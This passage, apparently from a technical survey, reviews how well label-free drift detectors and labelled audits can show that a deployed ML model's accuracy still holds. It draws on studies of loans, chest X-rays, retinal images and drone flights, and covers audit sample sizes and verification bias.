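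If the clinic can tolerate an error rate of 2%, its safety argument needs evidence that at most 1% of the answers have flipped, and the monitor can't provide that evidence.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this kind of change on 1.37 million real loans from the lender Lending Club. A simple model trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults up to 2018. Four monitors compared its scores, its confidence, the entropy of its predictions and the borrowers' features with those of 2008. Flipping between 3% and 25% of the default labels left all four readings exactly the same. Solozobov also added noise to three features, and the readings with up to 20% of labels flipped were identical to those with the same noise and no labels flipped.

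The results had to come out this way, and Solozobov presents them as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that the combined alarm was at "critical" every year from 2011, with or without flipped labels. An operator could not have learned about the flipped labels from either the presence or the absence of an alarm.

### When the inputs change too

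The proof requires P(X) to stay the same, and a defender of label-free monitoring can reply that real concept shifts rarely leave it unchanged. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that, without labels, they can detect a change in the inputs alone or in both inputs and answers, but not a change in the answers alone.

Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, agree that the last kind is undetectable without labels, but see no reason to think that combined changes are rare. They work with a trap whose optical sensor identifies flying insects by their wingbeats, which vary with temperature. If every species beats its wings faster, a frequency that used to indicate one species may now indicate another. This is a concept shift, but the overall distribution of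 frequencies has also moved, so a monitor can detect the change.

Souza and colleagues also describe two classes that slowly trade places until the inputs as a whole look as they did at the start, but with the labels reversed. Comparing the last window of inputs with the first reveals almost nothing. A monitor that also has the windows in between can follow each class as it moves, but only if the classes move in small steps, rather than swapping suddenly, and stay distinguishable on the way.

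"Hidden context" is information that affects the correct answer but is missing from the inputs. In the insect trap example, it is the temperature, which affects the insects and therefore the measurements. In the clinic example, it is the criterion in force, which has no effect on patients' blood. Whether a concept shift shows in the inputs therefore depends on its cause, so an engineer who relies on detecting it there has to justify that for each cause.

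Even when both the inputs and their relation to the correct answers change, the monitor responds only to the change in the inputs, as in Solozobov's combined runs. The size of the input change therefore does not indicate how much the relation has changed.

### A benchmark of detectors without labels

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) tested how well detectors work when the inputs do change. Of the 61 publications they found on the subject, only 10 described a suitable detector in enough detail to rebuild it. They tested seven of these on 11 real data streams.

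Only one stream had both known change points and stable periods between them, which are necessary for counting misses and false alarms. It comes from the insect trap and contains five abrupt changes of temperature among 52,848 measurements. The table shows each detector at the settings that gave it the best combined score:

| Detector | How it compares old and new data | Changes missed | Average delay (measurements) | Average gap between false alarms (measurements) |
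|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNDM | A statistical test on each feature | 0 of 5 | 146 | 4,927 |
| CSDDM | Tests within clusters of similar data | 0 of 5 | 220 | 2,328 |
| D3 | A classifier tries to tell old from new | 3 of 5 | 92 | 20,664 |
| IBDD | Mean squared difference | 2 of 5 | 211 | 2,451 |
| OCDD | Share of outliers | 1 of 5 | 340 | 3,348 |
| SPLL | Likelihood under a model of the old data | 1 of 5 | 133 | 5,185 |
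| UDetect | Average spread of the features | 1 of 5 | 248 | 1,446 |

The combined score is the time between false alarms divided by the detection delay, multiplied by the share of changes caught. D3 scored highest, with 104.6 against 33.7 for BNDM, although it missed three of the five changes. An engineer who needs to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing has changed would prefer BNDM. All these figures are optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues chose the settings knowing where the changes occurred.

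For the other ten streams, they had to judge detectors indirectly, by retraining a classifier after every alarm and measuring its accuracy. This mostly favoured detectors that raised frequent alarms. A second measure, the gain in accuracy per alarm, favoured detectors that raised few. Neither measure agreed consistently with the direct results from the insect stream.

Lukats and colleagues also wanted synthetic streams with known changes, but found few suitable ones. Many existing generators change only the rule that produces the labels and leave the features alone, which these detectors can't register. The team therefore built two new streams in which the features change too. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a good score on such streams is no evidence that a detector would detect a change in the labeling rule alone, because the benchmark leaves such changes out.

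### STUDD and the Real-Drift Detector

Some methods that don't need labels aim more directly at harmful changes. In *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), developers train a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. During operation, a monitor raises an alarm when the two start to disagree more often.

The method also assumes that a concept shift disturbs the agreement between the student and teacher models. But both models compute their answers from the input, so their disagreement is a function of X. It grows when inputs move into regions where the student imitates the teacher badly. After the committee's decision, the clinic's patients would produce as much disagreement as before. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their setting restricts them to P(X), the distribution of inputs.

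STUDD was tested on 19 streams, and the model was retrained after each alarm. Accuracy is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the correct answers and 1 for perfect agreement. On an insect stream with an abrupt change, STUDD reached 0.79, the same as a detector with access to all labels, compared with 0.56 for a model that was never retrained. On a stream about demand for rental bikes, STUDD never raised an alarm and ended at 0.02, while the detector with labels reached 0.31. A test on the individual features raised alarms almost constantly on the bike stream, so the inputs had changed, but not in a way that made student and teacher disagree.

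Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari (2023), in *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy*, propose the Real-Drift Detector, which is designed to ignore harmless changes. It uses labelled training data to build a decision tree that divides the inputs into regions, and keeps the regions in which one class clearly dominates. In operation, it checks whether the features within each region vary as much as they did in training, and raises an alarm if enough regions have changed. The method assumes that a harmful change moves inputs between these regions or alters their spread within them, while a harmless one mostly doesn't.

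Fuccellaro and colleagues built this assumption into their tests. They simulated "real" drift by shuffling the most informative quarter of the features or adding noise to them, and harmless "virtual" drift by doing the same to the least informative quarter. Both therefore changed the inputs, and neither resembled applying a new criterion to the same patients.

On these terms, the detector had the best combined score on seven of ten real datasets. But on data about forest types, it didn't raise an alarm in any run, even though corrupting the informative features cut a classifier's accuracy from 85% to below 50%. So the detector's assumption can fail even when the inputs change and accuracy falls sharply.

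### What labels can settle

With correct answers from operation, a monitor can detect a revised criterion. But Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, show that labels don't settle every question about concept shift. They distinguish two tasks. "Unsupervised" detection looks for a change in P(X) or in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, and "supervised" detection looks for a change in P(Y|X) specifically. (Under this definition, a detector of changes in the joint distribution counts as unsupervised even though it needs labels.)

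A detector is called universal if, given enough data, it raises alarms more often on every stream with a change than on any stream without one. Universal detectors exist for the unsupervised task but not for the supervised task, even when the detector receives every label.

"P(Y|X) has not changed" means that once the input is known, the date gives no further information about the answer, a property statisticians call conditional independence. To test it directly, an engineer would have to compare answers to the same input at different times, but camera images practically never repeat. Suppose people label certain dusk images "pedestrian" in March and nearly identical ones "no pedestrian" in April. The labelling rule may have changed, or it may always have depended on a small detail that differs between the two sets of images. More data won't settle which explanation is right unless something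 limits how fine such details can be. Hinder and colleagues rely on a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters, who proved that no test of conditional independence can have both a reliable false alarm rate and useful power in all cases.

Engineers can't always tell whether the inputs or the rule changed, but this does limited harm to a safety argument. The stationarity assumption concerns the joint distribution, and both explanations of the dusk images violate it. With labelled pairs of inputs and answers, a universal detector for changes in the joint distribution exists, so engineers can still find out that the validation conditions have ended.

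Many detectors that use labels monitor only a model's error rate, and Hinder and colleagues show that this can cause both false alarms and missed changes. Suppose three equally common inputs have the correct answers yes, yes and no, and a model must give them all the same answer. Its best choice is "yes", with an error rate of one third. If the correct answers become yes, no and yes, two of the three have changed, but "yes" is still the best choice and its error rate is still one third.

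Such a pair of labellings provably exists for every class of models with limited complexity, given enough different inputs. The number of possible labellings doubles with each additional input, while the number of combinations of best model and error rate grows much more slowly. With enough inputs, two labellings must therefore have the same best model and error rate. The error rate can also rise while the rule stays the same, as it did for the pedestrian detector in winter.

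If the safety claim is only about the average error rate, a concept shift that doesn't change this rate doesn't refute the claim. The shift may still be dangerous, for example if the network now makes fewer false detections but overlooks more people.

Hinder and colleagues built data streams with one concept shift and several changes in the inputs alone. ShapeDD, an unsupervised detector, caught the concept shift in 66% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset, and rarely raised an alarm in stable periods. Several detectors based on the error rate raised far more false alarms. Hinder and colleagues suggest using unsupervised detection to find candidate change points and a second test to check for concept shift. But the concept shift in these streams always coincided with a change in the inputs, so the results don't show that ShapeDD could detect a concept shift when the inputs stay the same.

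### Testable learning with distribution shift

In the theory that comes closest to what a safety argument needs, the monitor can reject. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), a learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from operation (called test data). It then either rejects or accepts, and if it accepts, it also outputs a classifier f̂.

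In the simplest version, one rule f from a known class C determines every correct answer, in training and in operation. The learner has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the error rate of f̂ in operation is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs in operation have the same distribution as in training, it accepts.

Soundness rules out a learner that always accepts, and completeness rules out one that always rejects. Acceptance guarantees a low error rate, however the inputs in operation have changed. An ordinary drift detector gives no bound on the error when it raises no alarm.

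One of the methods can be illustrated with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, assumed here to pass through the origin. The labelled data fix the boundary's position up to a small angle, so all the boundaries that fit the data agree about every input outside a thin wedge. The learner picks one of these boundaries and counts how many unlabelled inputs from operation fall inside the wedge. If only 0.5% do, the learner accepts, because the chosen boundary and the true one can disagree on at most about 0.5% of inputs. It rejects if many inputs have moved into the wedge.

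Klivans and colleagues also cover decision trees, intersections of linear classifiers and some logical formulas, under strong assumptions about the training inputs, such as a bell-shaped distribution. For other classes, including all convex shapes, they prove that any such learner takes time exponential in the number of features. None of these results applies to a neural network that detects pedestrians.

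The simplest version also assumes away concept shift, since the same f labels everything. For the general case, Klivans and colleagues use a quantity that is standard in the theory of distribution shift:

λ = min over f in C of [err_train(f) + err_test(f)]

λ is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the training distribution and the distribution in operation. If λ is small, one classifier can perform well on both. The soundness guarantee weakens from ε to O(λ) + ε, where O(λ) is at most a constant multiple of λ.

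The clinic shows why λ has to appear. Let C contain all rules of the form "diabetes if blood sugar is at least t", and let the training labels follow the old limit of 7.8 exactly. The patients' blood values have the same distribution in operation as in training. Now compare two situations:

- **The limit is still 7.8.** The rule with t = 7.8 makes no errors in training or in operation, so λ = 0.
- **The limit is now 7.0.** The rule with t = 7.8 is perfect in training and wrong about 4% of patients in operation. The rule with t = 7.0 has the opposite problem. Any limit in between divides the same 4% between the two, so λ = 4%.

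The learner receives the same labelled and unlabelled data in both situations, so it behaves the same way in both. By completeness, it accepts with high probability. Soundness in the first situation requires f̂ to agree with the old limit on all but a share ε of patients. The old and new limits disagree about 4% of patients, so in the second situation f̂ must be wrong about at least 4% − ε of all patients. No learner can avoid this, and Klivans and colleagues prove in general that an error of order λ is unavoidable.

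The guarantee therefore assumes that λ is small, which the test can't check because λ depends on labels. Developers can measure how well a rule fits the training labels, but computing err_test(f) requires correct answers from operation. If every correct answer in operation were reversed while the inputs stayed the same, λ would be 100% and the guarantee would no longer limit the error, yet the learner would still accept.

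The premise is still weaker than full stationarity. It allows the input distribution to change, but an engineer has to assume that some single classifier in the class fits both the old answers and the new ones. For the clinic, evidence for this assumption would have to come from the diagnostic guideline now in force, because more blood tests can't provide it.

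## How well have monitors without labels tracked real losses of accuracy?

A monitor without labels can't detect a change that affects only which answers are correct. Many real changes also alter the inputs, and only experiments can show how closely the monitor's alarms then match measured losses of accuracy.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, point out that an alarm can mean three different things:

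- **Detectable:** a statistical test finds a difference in whatever the monitor measures.
- **Task-relevant:** the change affects what the classifier uses, and so its outputs.
- **Harmful:** a chosen measure of performance gets worse.

The study tested two public chest X-ray classifiers on 2,000 images from a source that neither had been trained on, checking five diagnoses such as an enlarged heart. It then altered the images in ten ways, including brightness, blur and rotation, at three strengths each, which gave 30 conditions, or 60 combinations of classifier and condition.

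Two monitors compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images, using an approximation of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The feature monitor used 64 numbers that summarised the classifier's 1,024 features, and the output monitor used the five class scores.

### Changes that a classifier ignores

To separate detectable changes from relevant ones, Badea and colleagues used the fact that the last layer of these classifiers is linear. It turns the features h into class scores z = Wh + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. With 1,024 features and only 18 class scores, many directions δ satisfy Wδ = 0, and for each of them

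W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

Adding such a δ to the features of every image leaves the outputs unchanged, so it can't change any diagnosis. The experiment used three sizes of δ for each classifier. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the output monitor in none. The alarms correctly detected a change in the features, but that change had no effect on accuracy.

They also tried the reverse, making the smallest change to the features that would raise all the class scores by the same offset. On two further classifiers, the larger offsets worsened the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not). The output monitor detected all four of these cases, and the feature monitor detected none.

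On the altered images, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations and the output monitor in 52%. To relate the readings to harm, Badea and colleagues fitted a simple formula on nine kinds of alteration and one classifier, then used it to predict how much the tenth kind would worsen the other classifier's Brier score. Guessing the average harm of the nine kinds gave a mean error of 0.0148. Predictions from the two feature-based readings were no better, with errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164. Predictions from the shift in the average predicted probabilities had an error of 0.0068, less than half that of guessing the average.

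The ranking reversed when harm meant a loss of AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. The probability shift now had 1.63 times the error of the guess, and the MMD reading on the features had only 0.57 times. A monitor that tracks one kind of harm well can therefore track another poorly. In 22 of the 60 combinations, the change made the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies better. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all but two of the 60, which includes at least 20 of these 22.

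There are two reservations about the predictions of harm. Both original classifiers fell short of the average AUROC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had required in advance, scoring 0.73 and 0.71, and software produced all the alterations. Neither reservation applies to the result for changes with Wδ = 0, because it follows from the algebra. That result also held for the two further classifiers, which performed better.

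### Alarms during the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a natural change in the data in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. Their monitor combined features from an autoencoder with the classifier's outputs, and compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones.

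The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 in spring 2020 and later the end of the first wave, both with a delay. Meanwhile, the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

This was a false alarm about accuracy, but the validation conditions had in fact changed. The pandemic had altered both who came for an X-ray and what their lungs looked like. The classifier happened to stay accurate, at least as measured by AUROC. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC couldn't show whether the classifier recognised patients with the new disease. AUROC also depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so it can stay the same even if every predicted risk becomes too high. Averaging over findings can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Kore and colleagues simulated a different mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while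 scores for individual findings changed more.

The "correct answers" in this study came from software that reads radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a change in the patients can also affect such software and so hide a real loss of accuracy.

They also simulated changes by adding extra patients from one group to samples of 4,000 images. The monitor detected the change with 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With only 500 images, it did not detect extra men even at 50%. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

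### Eye images from a changed patient population

The simulated changes in Canada rarely affected accuracy much. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, chose groups of patients for whom accuracy did differ. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, using images from a dataset of 130,486 collected at clinics in California. They then supposed that the network was used on only one of the groups.

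Their best monitor was a classifier-based test, which trains a second network to tell new images from old ones. If that network does better than chance on images held back from its training, the two sets must differ. The test needs images from operation but no diagnoses. For each group, the table shows the test's detection rate with 500 test images from each set, alongside the grading network's measured performance. "Serious cases" are those with at least moderate disease, which a doctor should see.

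| Source of all new images | Correct grades | Serious cases found | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 87% | 66% | About 5% (false alarms) |
| Women | 88% | 66% | 4% with 1,000 training images, 79% with 30,000 |
| Latin American patients | 87% | 66% | Nearly all, with 2,000 training images |
| White patients | 90% | 54% | All, with 100 training images |
| Patients with further conditions, such as glaucoma | 84% | 82% | All, with 500 training images |
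| Images of merely adequate quality | 84% | 66% | All, with 500 training images |

Restricting the data to Latin American patients changes neither performance figure, and restricting it to women slightly raises one of them, so every detection of these two shifts is an alarm with no measured loss of performance. The shift to Latin American patients was hard to detect because they already made up 70% of the data. A shift to White patients, who made up 11%, was detected immediately.

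The change to white patients was harmful by one measure but not by another. The network graded more of their images correctly but missed nearly half of the serious cases. Most of the images show healthy eyes, so a network can become more accurate overall while getting worse at finding disease. For patients with additional conditions, the network graded fewer images correctly but missed a smaller share of the serious cases.

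With less data, harmful changes went undetected. When the second network had 1,000 training images, it detected the change to lower-quality images in 81% of trials with 100 test images, but in only 29% with 30. Two other tests generally did worse, including one that compared only the grading network's outputs. Images too poor for a doctor to interpret, which were absent from the original data, were much easier to detect, and about 150 images from each side of the comparison were enough.

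These changes were as extreme as possible, because every new image came from a single group. Koch and colleagues also varied the share of lower-quality images and found weaker changes harder to detect. They built the grading network as a demonstration and say it would not be fit for use as it stands.

### Monitors in hospitals and in the air

Studies closer to routine use show whether a monitor can run there, but they often lack the data to judge whether its alarms are correct. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring platform installed at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. The researchers fed it past chest X-rays together with the results of two commercial AI products. At one trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. The researchers report that 90% of these had real quality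 problems, but their breakdown covers only 66 images, or 85%. In most of the 66, the patient was badly positioned.

The number 78 is itself weak evidence about the images. Luis and colleagues set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of these same images' scores, to allow for chance, so the platform would have flagged a little under a tenth of almost any set.

A second part of the platform monitored each product's results with cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts. For every finding, it tested whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved, adjusting for age and sex. Four charts signalled a change. Each had a false alarm probability of about 5%, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, so some of the four signals may be due to chance. The researchers lost the matching data from the other trust because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days.

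At that trust, the doctors who reviewed the results accepted them more often as the sessions went on. This could mean that they had learned the product was reliable or that they had stopped checking. Without correct diagnoses to compare against, Luis and colleagues could not tell which, or whether any of the alarms coincided with a loss of accuracy.

The German Aerospace Center did collect labels when it tested a monitor in flight. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone over an airfield twelve times, standing in for an air taxi that must not land on people. A neural network searched the camera images for people, represented by mannequins. The operational design domain (ODD) allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees. Several flights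 deliberately broke these limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

The flights produced 6,993 images, of which the team labelled 587 at random:

| Images | Reports that were correct (precision) | Mannequins found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
| Within the ODD | 96% | 87% |

The network must have found fewer than 51% of the mannequins outside the limits, so the ODD monitor's alarms did coincide with a large loss of accuracy. This is the clearest link between alarms and harm in any of these studies. The monitor reads height, speed and tilt from ordinary sensors and does not examine the image. But the team set most of the violations far beyond the limits and did not publish results for each kind, so some kinds may have been harmless. Within the limits, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, with no ODD alarm.

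On the last flight, three layers of tape on the lens imitated a blurred camera. Of four simple image measures, only the amount of edges completely separated the blurred images from those of the other flights. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same. Torens and colleagues did not report how many mannequins the network found through the tape, so the test shows that the blur was detectable but not how much it affected the network's accuracy.

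### Losses in four clinical systems

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) measured actual losses of accuracy in four AI systems that doctors at one large healthcare organisation used for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts whether a patient will need intensive care, system B predicts sepsis, system C supports diagnosis from laboratory data, and system D predicts bad outcomes from scans. Nobody changed the models in that time.

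In the table, a calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low ones understated. The last two columns give the association between the slope and two signals that need no labels. A value of −0.42 means the slope is 0.42 standard deviations lower when the signal is one standard deviation higher.

| System | AUROC, validation → after month 6 | Calibration slope, validation → after month 6 | Association with missing inputs | Association with patient demographics |
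|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | −0.42 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| D | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

All four systems got worse. In A and B, the predicted risks became inaccurate within months, while the AUROC still looked normal. The associations with demographics were too weak to distinguish from zero, so a monitor that tracked only patient demographics would probably have given little warning. Missing inputs, such as laboratory values that had not arrived when the model ran, were a better sign.

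Kopanitsa reports associations but sets no alarm threshold, so the study gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate. Missing inputs and miscalibration grew over the same two years, and two quantities that grow together will correlate even if neither affects the other. The pooled analysis adjusts for time, which reduces this problem but can't remove it with four systems from one organisation.

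### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

A safety argument needs a figure for the error rate, and a drift alarm doesn't provide one. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of drift detection in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* and propose estimating the model's performance instead. Such estimates rely on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

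The simplest case is a known change in the mix of conditions, as when most of the pedestrian detector's trips moved to the evening. Weighting its day and night error rates by their new shares gave an estimated overall error rate of 2.6% without new labels, but this assumes that the error rate within each group has not changed. The method of Białek and colleagues, for yes-or-no predictions from tabular data, is also meant for covariate shift.

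**Average confidence.** If a network's confidence is right on average, its mean confidence estimates its accuracy. Networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first divide the class scores by a constant, the "temperature", chosen so that mean confidence on validation data equals the measured accuracy. They assume that the same correction still works in operation.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain why correcting confidence in the same way for all classes is often not enough. Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose a network answers "healthy" for 90% of patients, with 98% confidence, and is right 96% of the time. It answers "sick" for the rest, with 60% confidence, and is right 78% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are then both 94.2%,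 because the two errors cancel. If "sick" answers rise to 30%, and the confidence and accuracy of each kind of answer stay the same, mean confidence falls to 86.6% but accuracy falls only to 90.6%. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class and combine several confidence scores.

**Confidence thresholds.** Developers can also pick a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images scoring below it equals the validation error rate. If the pedestrian detector is wrong on 3% of validation images, they set the threshold so that 3% of those images score below it. If 7% of images score below it in operation, the estimated error rate is 7%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses this step to correct a score that combines two models. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, but the share of images below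 the threshold must keep rising and falling with the error rate.

Estimating accuracy from softmax confidence can fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains that softmax confidence reflects how much the known classes overlap. It is a poor guide to errors on inputs unlike anything the network has seen. The network may assign high confidence to wrong predictions on these inputs, and the estimated accuracy will then be too high.

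**Disagreement between models.** Suppose developers train many networks on the same task, and three-quarters of them report a pedestrian in certain images. If the group is calibrated, 75% of those images do contain one. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is also 37.5%. The same holds for any other split of the vote, so under this assumption the disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels, equals the average error rate. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree, and the estimate does not count that error.

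*ODP-Bench* (2025) checked the calibration assumption on two changed datasets and found that it did not hold. Disagreement still predicted performance well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. But rank correlation measures only whether the predictions come in the right order, so an estimate that is always ten points too high would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

Li and colleagues tested their own method in 6,572 settings across six tasks, mostly with changes in how the images were taken. Its estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods in real-world classification and over 50% lower in segmentation, where a model marks regions in an image. These are large gains, but a safety argument depends on the error that remains. If an earlier method was off by five percentage points, a 43% cut leaves an error of almost three points, which is larger than the rise of less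 than two points in the pedestrian detector's error rate after the change to evening driving.

In their X-ray tests, Badea and colleagues also included an estimator, a model trained to predict each image's error from the classifier's outputs. It explained only 6% to 8% of the variation, and its predictions of harm had a mean error of 0.0177, worse than the 0.0148 of simple guessing. They call this a weak version of a published method, so the result counts only against their version. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics* (2025) extended such estimates to other measures for chest X-rays, under real and simulated changes. According to Badea and colleagues, it also exposed ways the estimates fail.

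None of these estimates moves when only the correct answers change, since all of them are calculated from inputs and outputs.

### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

The studies differ in what they could have found:

| Study | Alarms without harm | Harm without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Badea and colleagues | Feature monitor: 6 of 6 changes that left every output intact | Feature monitor: 4 of 4 output changes that worsened the Brier score. Output monitor: none of the 4 |
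| Kore and colleagues | Alarms in the first COVID-19 wave, with a steady AUROC | Could not answer: average performance hardly fell |
| Koch and colleagues | Change to women only: 79% of trials with the largest training set | Change to lower-quality images: 19% of trials with 100 test images, 71% with 30 |
| Luis and colleagues | Could not answer: no correct diagnoses | Could not answer: no correct diagnoses |
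| Torens and colleagues | Not reported by type of violation | Could not answer: no measured loss within the limits |
| Kopanitsa | No alarm threshold | Could not answer: losses measured, but no alarm threshold |

Researchers found alarms without a loss of accuracy wherever they could look for them. These alarms burden whoever has to respond, but they do not make the absence of an alarm less trustworthy. A monitor that responds to every change, harmless or not, would be ideal for checking stationarity.

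If accuracy can fall without triggering an alarm, the absence of alarms is weaker evidence that accuracy has held. Only two of the six studies could count such misses, and both created the changes themselves, one by altering the outputs directly and the other by selecting patients. The Kopanitsa study came closest to measuring misses of natural losses, since it had real losses of accuracy and records of the inputs over the same months. Applying an alarm rule fixed in advance to those records would have given a miss rate, although four systems are too few for a precise one.

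## What has to be added before the assumption can be discharged?

The safety argument also needs the correct answers for a sample of operational inputs, because a monitor without them can't detect a change that affects only which answers are correct. In a labelled audit, engineers draw operational inputs at random, have people determine the correct answers, and count how often the model was wrong. Because the audit compares the model's outputs with current correct answers on current inputs, it estimates the current error rate whatever has changed.

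### How many labels an audit needs

If the error rate is p, the chance that n independent random inputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 images finds no errors, it supports an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. An error-free audit of 3,000 images supports a bound of 0.1%. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) also gives about 300 audits for a 1% limit.

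At 100 labels a day, it takes 30 days to show that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, and the cars are on the road all that time. Much higher rates can be detected sooner. If the true rate were 1%, the labels would reveal one error a day on average, and the chance of seeing none in three days would be about 5%. The rest of the month is needed to rule out rates closer to 0.1%.

The pedestrian detector does make errors, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose its error rate is 3%, as in validation, and the rest of the car can tolerate 4%. An audit that finds 9 errors in 300 images gives an upper bound of 5.2%, which is above the 4% limit. With 90 errors in 3,000 images, the bound is 3.6%. To have a 90% chance of showing that the rate is below 4%, the engineers need about 2,900 labels, which would take 29 days.

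Even then, the bound applies to the average over the audit period. If the manufacturer starts counting scooter riders as pedestrians 25 days into a 30-day audit, the error rate rises from 3% to 5% for the last five days, but the month's average is 3.3%. With 100 errors in 3,000 images, the upper bound is 3.9%, and the audit passes. Testing for a rise takes fewer labels than proving that the rate is low. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 800 labels, or eight days' worth, are enough to catch this rise nine times out of ten.

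The sample has to come from the inputs that the system acts on. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* studies models that select the most promising of many candidates. Two of these models had nearly the same failure rate in an ordinary audit (24.7% and 25.2%), but in use one never failed and the other always did, because the selected candidates were not typical. SMIRK's network processes an image only after the radar detects an object, so its engineers would have to audit those images rather than random camera frames.

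The labels also have to be right. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) assumes error-free labels and requires engineers to fix the sampling plan before they look at any labels. If annotators mislabel 1% of images at random, a network with a 3% error rate will appear to have a 3.9% error rate. A systematic mistake is worse. If annotators still follow the old rule about scooters, the measured error rate will be 3% when the true rate is 5%.

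### Why flagged inputs are a biased sample

Labeling only the images that the out-of-distribution detector flags saves money, but it can miss a rise in the overall error rate. Suppose the detector flags 5% of images, and the network is wrong on 20% of those and 2.1% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 3%. If the new scooter rule then makes another 2% of all answers wrong, all on unflagged images, the overall rate rises to 5%, but the rate among flagged images stays at 20%.

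Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias, the subject of *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025). It arises when a test result influences which patients get the definitive diagnosis. The remedy is to give every input a known, non-zero chance of selection and to weight each audited input by the inverse of that chance:

ê = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of operational inputs, πᵢ is the chance of selecting input i, Lᵢ is 1 if the model got that input wrong and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the audited inputs.

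*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated algorithms that identify patients from health records. Ignoring the fact that flagged and unflagged patients were checked at different rates produced substantial bias. Methods that used each patient's known chance of being selected for checking removed almost all the bias in accuracy and specificity, and overestimated sensitivity by about half a percentage point. These methods did worse when the chance of a check depended on the true diagnosis, as it might if doctors follow up the patients who look ill.

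Most of the labels should go to images the out-of-distribution detector did not flag. With 1,000 labels, simple random sampling estimates the pedestrian detector's error rate with a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. Using half the labels on flagged images raises the standard error to 0.62. The best split is about 130 flagged and 870 unflagged images, which lowers it to 0.49.

Choosing the images with the lowest network confidence causes the same bias. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that such methods over-represent difficult cases by design, and recommends that archives record how each label was chosen, because later users may want to evaluate a model with those labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which audits the labels of existing datasets, adapts its sampling as results come in but keeps a 30% simple random component in its error-rate experiments.

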